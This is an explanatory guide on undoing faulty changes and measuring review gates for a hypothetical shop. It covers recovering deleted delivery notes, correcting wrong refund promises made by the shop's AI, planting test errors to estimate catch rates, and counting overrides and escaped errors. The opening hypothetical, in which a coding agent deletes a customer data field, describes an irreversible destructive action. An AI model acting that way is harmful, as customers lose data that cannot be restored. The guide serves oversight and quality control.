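When a faulty change gets through, engineers should first stop the damage by reverting the change or switching off the feature, then look for the cause. Cloudflare ended its December outage by restoring the old setting, though that couldn't recover the requests that had already failed.

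Lost data is harder to repair than faulty code. Suppose that at 2 p.m. a coding agent deletes the field that holds customers' delivery notes, such as "ring the side bell". An engineer reverts the change ten minutes later, but the field returns empty. The last backup is from 2 a.m., so restoring the whole database would erase twelve hours of orders. The engineers can copy just the notes from the backup, but those written since 2 a.m. are gone. If the shop keeps backups for two weeks and notices the fault after a month, it has lost every note written before the deletion.

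The shop can make such a change reversible by splitting it into two releases. The first stops using the field but keeps the data. If nothing breaks for 30 days, the second, which needs its own approval, deletes the data.

### Correcting a message

Suppose an outdated prompt leads the shop's AI to promise 300 islanders a refund of £18 instead of £9. Correcting the prompt prevents new mistakes, but 300 customers still expect £18. The shop has to find all of them, including those who never complained. Searching for "£18" would miss a promise to refund "the full delivery fee". Checking every refund reply sent while the outdated prompt was live is safer, but the shop can do this only if it recorded which prompt version was used for each message.

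Each customer should then hear what was wrong, what the policy is, and what the shop will do about it. This correction is a bulk message, so it needs the same checks as any other. Support staff need it before the customers do, or they may contradict it on the phone.

The shop also has to decide whether to honour the promise. Paying everyone the extra £9 would cost £2,700. If it refuses, one in five customers might complain, and each complaint would cost £50 in staff time and lost goodwill, or £3,000 in total. Honouring the promise is slightly cheaper and treats customers better.

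If the AI had promised £200 too much each time, honouring every promise would cost £60,000. The shop might then refuse most claims but pay customers who, like Moffatt, spent money because of what the AI told them. The law may require more, so a lawyer should see the plan before the shop sends the correction.

Mistakes that favour the shop are easier to overlook, because a customer who is wrongly told she is owed nothing will often accept it. The shop should look for these customers in the same search and pay them without waiting for a claim.

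### Testing a gate with planted errors

A company can measure how many faults a gate catches by planting errors in its queue. A shop, for example, might change an amount in a draft reply, attach the wrong customer's address, or submit a refund function that pays twice. The shop knows the right answer in advance, so nobody has to argue about it later. This helps because Trębacz and colleagues found that even very experienced engineers struggle to judge whether a review comment on someone else's code is correct. OpenAI tests its reviewer of Codex's actions on partly artificial cases because its ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous ones.

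If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%. With only 50 errors, chance alone gives a margin of about 13 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.13

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%. Narrowing this range by half would require a sample of four times as many errors. If another team catches 40 of 50 errors, its ten-point lead could easily be due to chance.

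The average can also hide a serious weakness. The reviewers might have caught all 20 obvious errors, such as a missing name, but only 15 of the 30 wrong refunds. The shop should report each kind separately, even though the margins of error will be wider. It should also measure how often reviewers reject sound items, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors.

Reviewers should know that the shop plants errors, but not when. If 50 arrive in one afternoon, everyone will read more carefully than usual. Planting five a week among 1,000 held replies takes ten weeks but better measures how carefully reviewers normally read. Separate software must stop every planted error that a reviewer approves, so that none reaches a customer or the live product.

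The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers missed. If they stopped 70 genuine errors in a month and catch 70% of all errors, there were about 100 errors, and about 30 got through. With the margin of error included, the number that got through could be from 14 to 53. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The test can't cover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

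### Counting overrides and escaped errors

The override rate shows how often people reject a block. It leaves out mistaken blocks that engineers accepted, and it counts a justified hotfix the same as a careless shortcut. A rate of zero may only mean that people bypass the gate in a less visible way, such as through an administrator's exemption. The shop should count every kind of bypass, measure overrides as a share of blocks rather than of all changes, and check how many overridden changes later caused problems.

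Escaped errors are faults that the gate approved and someone found later, through an incident, a complaint or a sample. They are the most direct evidence of harm, but the count depends on who is looking for them. If the planted errors suggest that 30 faults got through and customers reported only six, most of the harm went unnoticed. The count may also rise when the shop improves its monitoring, or fall when complaining becomes harder, even though the gate hasn't changed.

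The shop can use each escaped error to improve the gate if someone records how it got through. Reimann describes an AI system that has assessed more than 200 of Cloudflare's incident reports since May 2026. It found missing follow-up actions, incomplete timelines and missing details about how staff detected the problem. For serious incidents, Cloudflare doesn't accept a report as complete until its authors have dealt with every finding. The shop could also require each report to name the gate that approved the item and describe what the approver saw. After correcting the gate, it can plant similar errors to test the correction.
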